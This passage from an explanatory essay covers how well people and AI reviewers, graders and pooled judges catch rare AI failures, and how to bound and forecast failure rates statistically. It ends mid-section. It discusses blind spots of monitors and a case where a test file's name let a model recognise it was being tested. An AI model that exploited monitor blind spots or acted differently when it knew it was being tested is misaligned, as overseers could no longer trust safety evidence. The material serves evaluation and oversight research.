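The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a program was correct. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with one another's, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no agreement beyond chance, but only 0.49 with the correct answers. This suggests that they made some of the same mistakes. A clinic that measured only how often its nurses agreed could easily overestimate how often they were right.

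Experts also disagree. In Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, three economists or social scientists with doctorates judged research produced by AI. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, which researchers usually call substantial. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

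Two reviewers can agree on most outputs and still disagree often about rare failures. If each flags half of all outputs, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.67 means that they agree on about 83%. If each flags only 5%, chance agreement is 90.5%, and the same kappa means that they agree on about 97%. But each would accept nearly a third of the outputs that the other flagged.

Reviewers can disagree for several reasons. If two nurses notice the same problems but one has a lower threshold for flagging a draft, she will flag every draft her colleague flags and some others. If each flags drafts that the other accepts, they are probably noticing different problems or using different standards. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone who looks for unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. A hiring model that accepts equal shares of men and women may still reject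 a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it is fair without either having missed anything.

Reviewers may also want more evidence for some conclusions than for others. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, their general readiness to believe, and their tendency to accept claims that fit their views. A doctor who dislikes prescribing antibiotics might need stronger evidence of a mistake before rejecting a draft that advises against them. Averaging her judgement with those of like-minded colleagues would not correct this bias.

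For rare failures, re-examining every draft that anyone flags is often better than taking a majority vote. If two nurses each miss 54% of bad drafts and their mistakes are independent, only 29% of bad drafts would be missed by both. Together they would flag about 3.6% of good drafts, compared with 1.8% for one nurse. Real mistakes overlap, so adding a second reviewer would help less than this, but a nurse and a pharmacist would catch more than two nurses with the same training.

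### Green's case against human oversight

Reviewers often see a recommendation, such as a label or a risk score, alongside the output. Research on automation shows that people rely on such advice too much, a tendency called automation bias. Green bases much of his criticism of oversight laws on this tendency. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

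People also reject good advice. According to Green, American judges frequently override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Instructions and training reduce automation bias but do not remove it. Explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations, much as plausible charts reassured the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study.

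Green also argues that catching an algorithm's mistakes is harder than making the original prediction. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then give the same staff this harder task. A law that requires human oversight can also make a faulty algorithm seem safe and leave a junior official to take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

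A person can improve the output of a system that is more accurate than they are. Suppose the clinics' software sorts 950 of 1,000 messages correctly. A nurse who corrects 60% of its 50 errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers fixes 30 and spoils 19. She improves the result even if she would have sorted the messages less accurately on her own. But if she wrongly changes 5% of the correct answers, she spoils about 48 and makes the result worse. Whether she helps depends on how many of the software's errors she notices and how readily she overrides it.

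Reviewers can use a much lower threshold for flagging outputs before release than people supervising a system in use, because false alarms do little harm at that stage. If a nurse wrongly flags a draft during testing, a colleague takes a second look, whereas a defendant may go to jail if a judge wrongly overrides a recommendation.

Oversight has also worked in some cases. Sterz and colleagues mention studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors, although they add that training and displaying confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits. Green himself notes that staff who screened child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepts that better-designed procedures may help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. At the clinics, the nurse could mark each message urgent or routine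 before the software's label appears, so that she has her own answer to compare it with.

Green's most useful demand is that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. EDPS (2025), a report by the European Union's data protection supervisor, similarly defines effective oversight as involvement that has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By that definition, showing that a nurse provides effective oversight requires comparing results with and without her.

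### Human checkpoints in AI research

Zhu and colleagues made such a comparison using 280 runs of an AI research system. In each run, software agents using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a social science question, analysed one of four datasets and drafted a paper. In the unconstrained version, the agents did everything themselves. In the constrained version, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the results, and a human researcher had to approve the question, the method and the decision to publish. The researcher approved the method before seeing the final estimates, so attractive results could not influence the choice of method.

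In the main experiment, the researchers ran each version 100 times and counted critical failures in 72% of unconstrained runs and 16% of constrained runs. The difference was largest on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the unconstrained system failed in 88% of runs, perhaps because the model knew little about such records.

Only part of this improvement can come from the people, because the constrained version also had the fixed programs. In 80 further runs, the researchers switched the human checkpoints and the fixed programs on and off separately, with 20 runs for each combination. Adding the checkpoints cut failures from 35% to 20% with the fixed programs and from 70% to 45% without them. Both comparisons favour the checkpoints, but with so few runs, chance could produce differences of this size.

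The headline figures also depend on what the study counts as success. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the human researcher found a serious flaw and refused to approve the study, since the flaw had been contained. The unconstrained version had nobody who could refuse. In the constrained version, 35% of runs failed the criterion for a credible causal method, but only 16% counted as failures, so at least 19 runs failed that criterion without being counted as failures. Most of these were probably refusals. On the causal criterion alone, the failure rate fell by about half, from 69% to 35%, while the headline rate fell by more than three-quarters.

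Counting refusals as successes makes sense if the goal is to keep bad work from being published, which is also the purpose of a checkpoint before release. But by this measure, a researcher who refused every study would have a failure rate of zero. Judging the checkpoints properly would require counting the false alarms, which are sound studies that people refused. The scoring may also have been less neutral than planned. The three evaluators were not supposed to know which version had produced a record, but a record that ended in a human refusal could only have come from a version with checkpoints.

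One case suggests that the checkpoints helped because a test exposed a flaw that the human researcher would otherwise have had to find by reading a fluent draft. The system tried to estimate whether a health insurance scheme in rural China had reduced inflammation, using city residents for comparison. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a fixed statistical test showed that they were not. The AI reviewers at first played down the problem and suggested repairs. The human researcher refused to approve the study after further rounds of criticism made the problem explicit.

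The study did not measure how long people spent at the checkpoints, what they looked at, or whether different researchers would have made the same decisions. It is therefore better evidence for the combination of fixed programs and human approval than for any particular way of reviewing.

### What reviewers need

Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection and list three conditions for it to succeed. Their framework is about systems in use, but the conditions apply equally to a nurse who reads drafts before release.

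She needs the relevant information. If the screen shows only the patient's message and the draft reply, she can't know that the patient takes blood thinners, however carefully she reads. The clinics could show her the medication list. They could also warn her when a case is of a kind that the software handles badly. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) proposes such warnings for users who have no independent way to check an output.

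A reviewer must also notice the information that reveals an error. She is likely to miss a medication list on a second tab, and people are bad at staying alert through long stretches in which nothing happens. Short sessions, deliberately planted failures, and showing the riskiest drafts first might help.

Finally, she must interpret what she notices correctly. For example, she needs to know that a slight headache after a bump on the head means something different in a patient on blood thinners. Written standards for what counts as a bad draft would help her. Feedback on her past decisions would also help, because she can learn little from misses she never hears about.

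Gaube and colleagues add two conditions for acting on a problem. The reviewer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a suitable intervention with acceptable drawbacks has to be available. They tried their framework on four examples. In the hiring example, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and each might leave the job to the other. The framework helped them find gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether filling those gaps would reduce harm.

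Incentives can undo all of this. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets may reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If the clinics expect the nurse to read 60 drafts an hour, she has one minute for each. Accepting a draft takes a click, while flagging it means writing an explanation, so every flag puts her behind schedule. She will soon want a great deal of evidence before she flags anything, even if the clinics have told her that they fear misses most.

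## Using AI to help reviewers

A nurse with a minute for each draft reply doesn't have time to look up every drug the patient takes, but an AI reviewer can. An AI critic could list possible problems beside each draft and leave the decision to the nurse. An AI grader could label every draft in a large test run as acceptable or bad, while nurses check a sample of its labels. The clinics could also combine several AI reviewers, for example by sending a nurse any draft that at least one of them flags.

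### Critics that point out problems

OpenAI tried the first arrangement on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in programs written by ChatGPT. To get programs with known faults, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered program, and CriticGPT was trained on these ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

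The researchers compared the models' critiques with those of experienced programmers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters, who did not know who wrote each critique, preferred the models' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. People had already noticed all of the naturally occurring errors, so the 63% does not cover errors that people overlook.

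CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. When programmers started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than unaided people's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than unaided people's.

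The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that somebody had rated "flawless". When people reviewed the answers it objected to, they agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a serious problem. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave a similarly low rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures suggest that a critic can help people decide which approved outputs to read again. They don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding errors, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out.

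Newer critics miss very little in some fields and much more in others. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests reviewers of the code that describes computer chips. In one comparison, five models each caught at least 110 of 114 bugs, but they also routinely rejected correct code. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), by contrast, examined reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Two AI reviewers that wrote substantial comments raised only 3.9% and 3.2% of the concerns that people had raised. One of them praised a file's handling of folders, although the file referred to a folder that did not exist.

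Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI and human reviewers of scientific papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The best human reviewer of each paper was correct 92% of the time on average, and the three AI reviewers 82–86% of the time. But 60% of the criticisms by the best AI reviewer, which used GPT-5.2, met all three standards, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit, which may have raised the AI reviewers' average because they had to leave out minor points.

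The AI reviewers were good at laborious checks, such as reading a paper's code. But they often misjudged what was normal in a field, and they sometimes wrongly reported that something was missing. One reported that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. An author can quickly refute such a claim, but a reviewer who doesn't know the paper well may believe it.

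### How people use the advice

People correct fewer of an AI's mistakes when they can see its answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On questions that the model Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups of three unaided people were right 36.7% of the time. Groups that saw three possible answers from the model, with a reason for each, were right 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the groups that saw the answers did better on the questions the model got right.

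In another form of assistance, a model split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, but people again corrected fewer of the model's errors. A clinic that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that this assistant had improved its review, even though the nurses caught less of what the assistant missed. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons do not prove the assistance caused these changes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people likewise adopted a model's wrong suggestions 61% of the time.

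The way an assistant presents its findings may affect how well people review them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts relied too much on an assistant that gave its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited passages in court files made people faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The clinics could therefore have the critic highlight "blood thinner" in the patient's medication list and let the nurse decide what follows from it.

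AI reviewers can also trust a draft too much. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model check short financial briefs drafted by a smaller Claude model. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the source of each. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When the reviewer had the true error rate, no wrong figure remained in the final briefs. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error.

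The reviewer had followed its instructions sensibly. Its prompt counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Nine lookups would take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of only 18 minutes. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, so the false error rate had made it check less but had not made it worse at correcting errors. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In many reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment used one model, explicit time penalties and planted errors, so the size of the effect may differ for other reviewers. A developer could avoid the problem in this task by requiring the reviewer to look up every figure.

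### How a grader distorts a failure rate

An AI grader can label far more outputs than people can, and developers such as OpenAI use graders to forecast failure rates after release. But when failures are rare, even a few grading mistakes can make the estimated failure rate badly wrong.

Suppose the clinics' software writes 100,000 draft replies, ten of which are dangerous. A grader has a sensitivity of 80%, in the doctors' sense that it flags 80% of bad drafts. It has a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it accepts 99.9% of good ones. On average, it would produce these results:

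| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good drafts | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
| All drafts | 108 | 99,892 | 100,000 |

The clinics would see 108 flags, only eight of them real, and might conclude that the failure rate is almost 11 times as high as it is. When failures are common, the flags understate the rate instead. If half the drafts were bad, the grader would flag only about 40% of all drafts.

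Both distortions follow from the same equation:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving it for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI graders:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

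For the clinics, this is (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.0001, which is 10 in 100,000.

The clinics can use the formula only if they know the grader's sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate both from cases that people have labelled. These cases must include a random sample of the drafts the grader accepted. If nurses read only the 108 flagged drafts, they will find the eight real failures and the 100 false alarms, but not the two missed failures among the 99,892 accepted drafts. They would see the same flags if the grader had missed 1,000 failures. If nurses read every flagged draft but only one in ten accepted drafts, each accepted draft they read must count ten times in the calculation.

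Kim and colleagues used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so they used a grader, which had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 pairs that people had labelled. After correction, about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers made the same point, compared with 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers. The grader's error rates imply that it had matched about 6% of the human pairs, so the correction nearly halved the human figure but hardly changed the AI figure.

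When failures are very rare, a small error in the assumed specificity changes the corrected rate enormously. If the clinics' grader had a specificity of 99.89%, it would produce about 118 flags, and a clinic that assumed 99.9% would calculate a true rate of more than 22 in 100,000. If the specificity were 99.91%, the same calculation would give a negative rate. Nurses would have to label about 100,000 good drafts to estimate specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. It would be better for them to read all 108 flags, which removes the false alarms directly, and focus on estimating how many failures the grader missed.

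The correction also becomes unstable when a grader can barely tell good outputs from bad, because the formula's denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that developers can reuse a grader's measured error rates on a new model only if the grader is equally accurate on that model's outputs. The grader may be less accurate if the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive.

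*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which an automated check missed every defect that people found in an AI agent taking orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People found 23 defects in 100 test conversations, such as mishandled order confirmations. A check that flags nothing has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so the formula can't correct its results because it would divide by zero. The AI grader's notes often described the defects, but the developers had based the check only on crashes and a few fixed rules. They discovered this because people read the conversations that had passed.

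### Pooling several AI reviewers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to measure how much pooling the findings of several AI systems can help. Some errors were false statements and others were deletions, such as a missing sentence on how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Litvak made the final set subtle because the early errors were too easy. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding two commercial tools raised the total to 93.

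All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would wonder whether the researchers had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A reviewer can notice a missing statement only by knowing that it should be there, whereas a false number can contradict something else in the paper. A checklist of required statements might catch some of the seven.

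The test did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Some may have identified real flaws in the original papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found similar results in eight fields. The best system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. The team also opened its reviewer to the public, and users complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

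Pooling the findings of several AI reviewers catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. Dong (2026) measured this trade-off in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, using short programs that had passed their visible tests. The AI reviewers had to find the programs that failed a larger, hidden set of tests.

| Readings pooled | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
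|---|---|---|
| Eight, by one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty, by three families of models | 48.2% | 36.0% |

A single reading by the first model caught only 10.7% of the faulty programs. The faults were difficult, and many involved behaviour that the written instructions left unclear. A team that pooled all 20 readings would still miss more than half of the faulty programs and would have to recheck more than a third of the correct ones.

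A majority vote produces fewer false alarms, but AI judges can share mistakes, as the students who sorted blood cells did. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth:

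effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

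All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these answers may have been defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Kohli's result is compatible with Litvak's because Kohli's judges voted, while Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system found it.

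Reviews by two different models may catch more errors than two reviews by the same model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents produced by a Claude model. One review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7% of them, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4's greater ability may explain much of the gain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer, so reviewers chosen only for accuracy may miss the same errors.

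### Errors that AI systems share

If an AI system's work contains errors that both people and other AI systems overlook, adding reviewers may increase confidence in the work without catching the errors. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI make this argument about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some researchers plan to have AI agents do more and more of this work, including producing the evidence that the next model is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this evidence could be convincing but wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

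They argue that such work is hard to judge. For example, a researcher must decide how much a good score on an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour after release, and people often get such questions wrong. Training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. One might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model would learn from the name that it was being tested. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous model.

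Agents built on the same model may also repeat one another's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each offering evidence that a new model is safe and each with a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they all mislead when it is false, the chance is at least 10%. A reviewer could read every paper carefully, find no errors, and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

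The pooling results support part of this argument. Nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones, and AI reviewers of scientific papers repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. A developer who treated nine approvals as nearly certain proof would make the mistake that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

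Litvak's test counts against a stronger version of the argument, in which AI reviewers share nearly all their blind spots, because other models found 20 errors beyond the 71 that GPT-5.5 found. But the test is much easier than the situation Bowkis and colleagues worry about. People had written the papers, and Litvak had planted the errors. Nobody had trained an author to produce work that reviewers would approve, so there was no pressure to remove only the errors that reviewers could see. Because he had planted the errors, Litvak also knew that every system had missed seven of them, but with real work nobody would know that those seven existed.

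Pooling therefore helps find more errors, but it is a poor way to prove that none remain. It should work better when the reviewers differ in more than who developed them. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and models. So people add something that another model does not, though they may lose much of it if they see the model's answer before making up their own minds.

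Ordinary programs add another kind of check. In one of Dong's studies, a program traced every number in a scientific report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own records, but none of the 25 in which the report and records agreed on a false result. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. At the clinics, a program could compare every dose in a draft with the patient's record, an AI critic could look for advice that makes no medical sense, and a nurse could judge the draft before seeing either set of findings.

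## How many cases must be checked to find a rare failure

An AI critic, a dose-checking program and a nurse can catch a dangerous draft only if the test contains one. Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of all cases, and the reviewers examine n cases picked at random. All n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the test contains at least one failure has the same form as for repeated red-team attempts:

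1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The approximation works when p is small. The product np is the average number of failures in a test of that size.

Suppose the clinics' supplier sells the reply software worldwide, and once in 100,000 uses it drafts a reply telling a patient to take a dangerous dose. A test of 10,000 drafts contains 0.1 of these failures on average and has only a 9.5% chance of containing any. If people use the software ten million times a day, the failure occurs about 100 times a day. The table shows how the chance of finding the failure grows with the size of the test.

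| Drafts tested | Chance that at least one has the failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A nurse who spent ten minutes on each of 300,000 drafts would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work.

### What a clean test shows

Reviewers usually know n and want to know p. If they found no failures, they can work out the highest failure rate that would still give them a 5% chance of such a clean result:

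(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, which says that if n cases show no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the clinics found no failures of some kind in 10,000 messages, the bound would be 3 in 10,000. At 200,000 messages a year, there could still be up to 60 failures a year.

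The bound is higher if the test contains failures. The clinics found three head injuries marked routine in 10,000 messages, which suggests 60 a year, but the 95% upper bound is about 7.8 in 10,000, or 155 a year.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming to have had no deaths or complications. Drug developers use it when a side effect never appears in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. For a subgroup, n is the number of cases in that subgroup. Only 200 of the clinics' test messages came from relatives, so if none of them showed a failure, the bound for relatives' messages would be 1.5%, 50 times the bound for all messages.

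A set of runs with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) concerns failures such as writing code that leaks information through its running time. Two thousand runs of each model typically produced no failures, before or after extra training on secure code. The upper bound is 0.15% in both cases, so the runs can't show whether the training helped. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure.

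*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. One popular benchmark has 520 prompts. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts is about 14 times as likely to get through all 520 without a failure as a model that fails on 1%, so a clean result is good evidence that a developer has halved a failure rate of 1%. But a model that fails on 0.05% of prompts is only 1.3 times as likely to get a clean result as one that fails on 0.1%, so for rarer failures a clean result is very weak evidence of the same improvement.

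Skilled red teaming can provide much more evidence per attempt. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign would then be as much evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 prompts without a failure at the lower pair of rates. However, those two percentages are difficult to know.

### Reviewers who miss failures

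The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers recognise only a share s of failures, each case has a probability of ps of containing a failure that they recognise. Replacing p with ps in the derivation gives a new bound:

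p ≈ 3/(ns)

A nurse who misses 54% of bad drafts catches 46% of them, so her s is 0.46. If she reads 10,000 drafts and flags none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6.5 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 for a reader who catches every bad draft. If she missed 90% of bad drafts, the bound would be 30 in 10,000. The automated check on the coffee brand's agent had an s of zero, so its clean results set no bound on the failure rate.

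The clinics could measure s by planting known failures among the drafts. But planting many would probably make the measured s too high and the bound too low, because of the prevalence effect.

### When test cases differ from real ones

Both bounds apply only to cases like those in the test. If the clinics' test messages all date from summer, and a dangerous kind of message is five times as common in winter, the winter failure rate could be five times the bound. The cases must also be independent. A tester can turn ten CheckList templates into 10,000 sentences, but if the model handles all the sentences from one template the same way, the test has only ten independent cases.

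For agents that work in steps, the bound also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it never completes one. The testers want to be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%.

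If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the test results support this conclusion for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it can retry each step until it succeeds, and the same results support the conclusion for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the starting points the testers prepared. The test does not check this assumption.

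### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a query may produce a harmful answer only once in 1,000 tries. A tester who runs that query once will almost certainly see a harmless answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses this variation to forecast failures that a test is too small to reveal. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces a given behaviour.

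Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to contain worse ones. Suppose the worst query in a typical set of 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a typical set of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%.

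Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores, the share S of queries that score above ψ often follows a simple pattern:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers find a and b by fitting this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability. They can also estimate the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when people send n queries once each. This can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

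In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were that close.

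Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

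The forecasts depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test, because only ten scores determine the line. The test may also be too small to include the most dangerous kind of query. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries after release come from the same source as those in the test, so the method can't account for attackers who learn from failed attempts or for people who find new uses for the model. They tested forecasts across at most three powers of ten, but a popular model may answer billions of queries.

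To save computing time, they also mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, avoid this shortcut by sampling answers from an altered, less safe version of the model, where harmful answers are common. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This estimates the original model's failure rate with far fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can change a query's risk by several powers of ten, so a tester who tries only one wording may badly misjudge the risk.

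### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A forecast for real use needs queries like those people will actually send, and a company that already runs a chatbot has millions of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes how the company uses them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. The method has five steps:

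1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing identifying information. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for a set of AI graders, which then measure how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
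5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the real rates with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of failure, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. They then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

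### Where the forecasts did well

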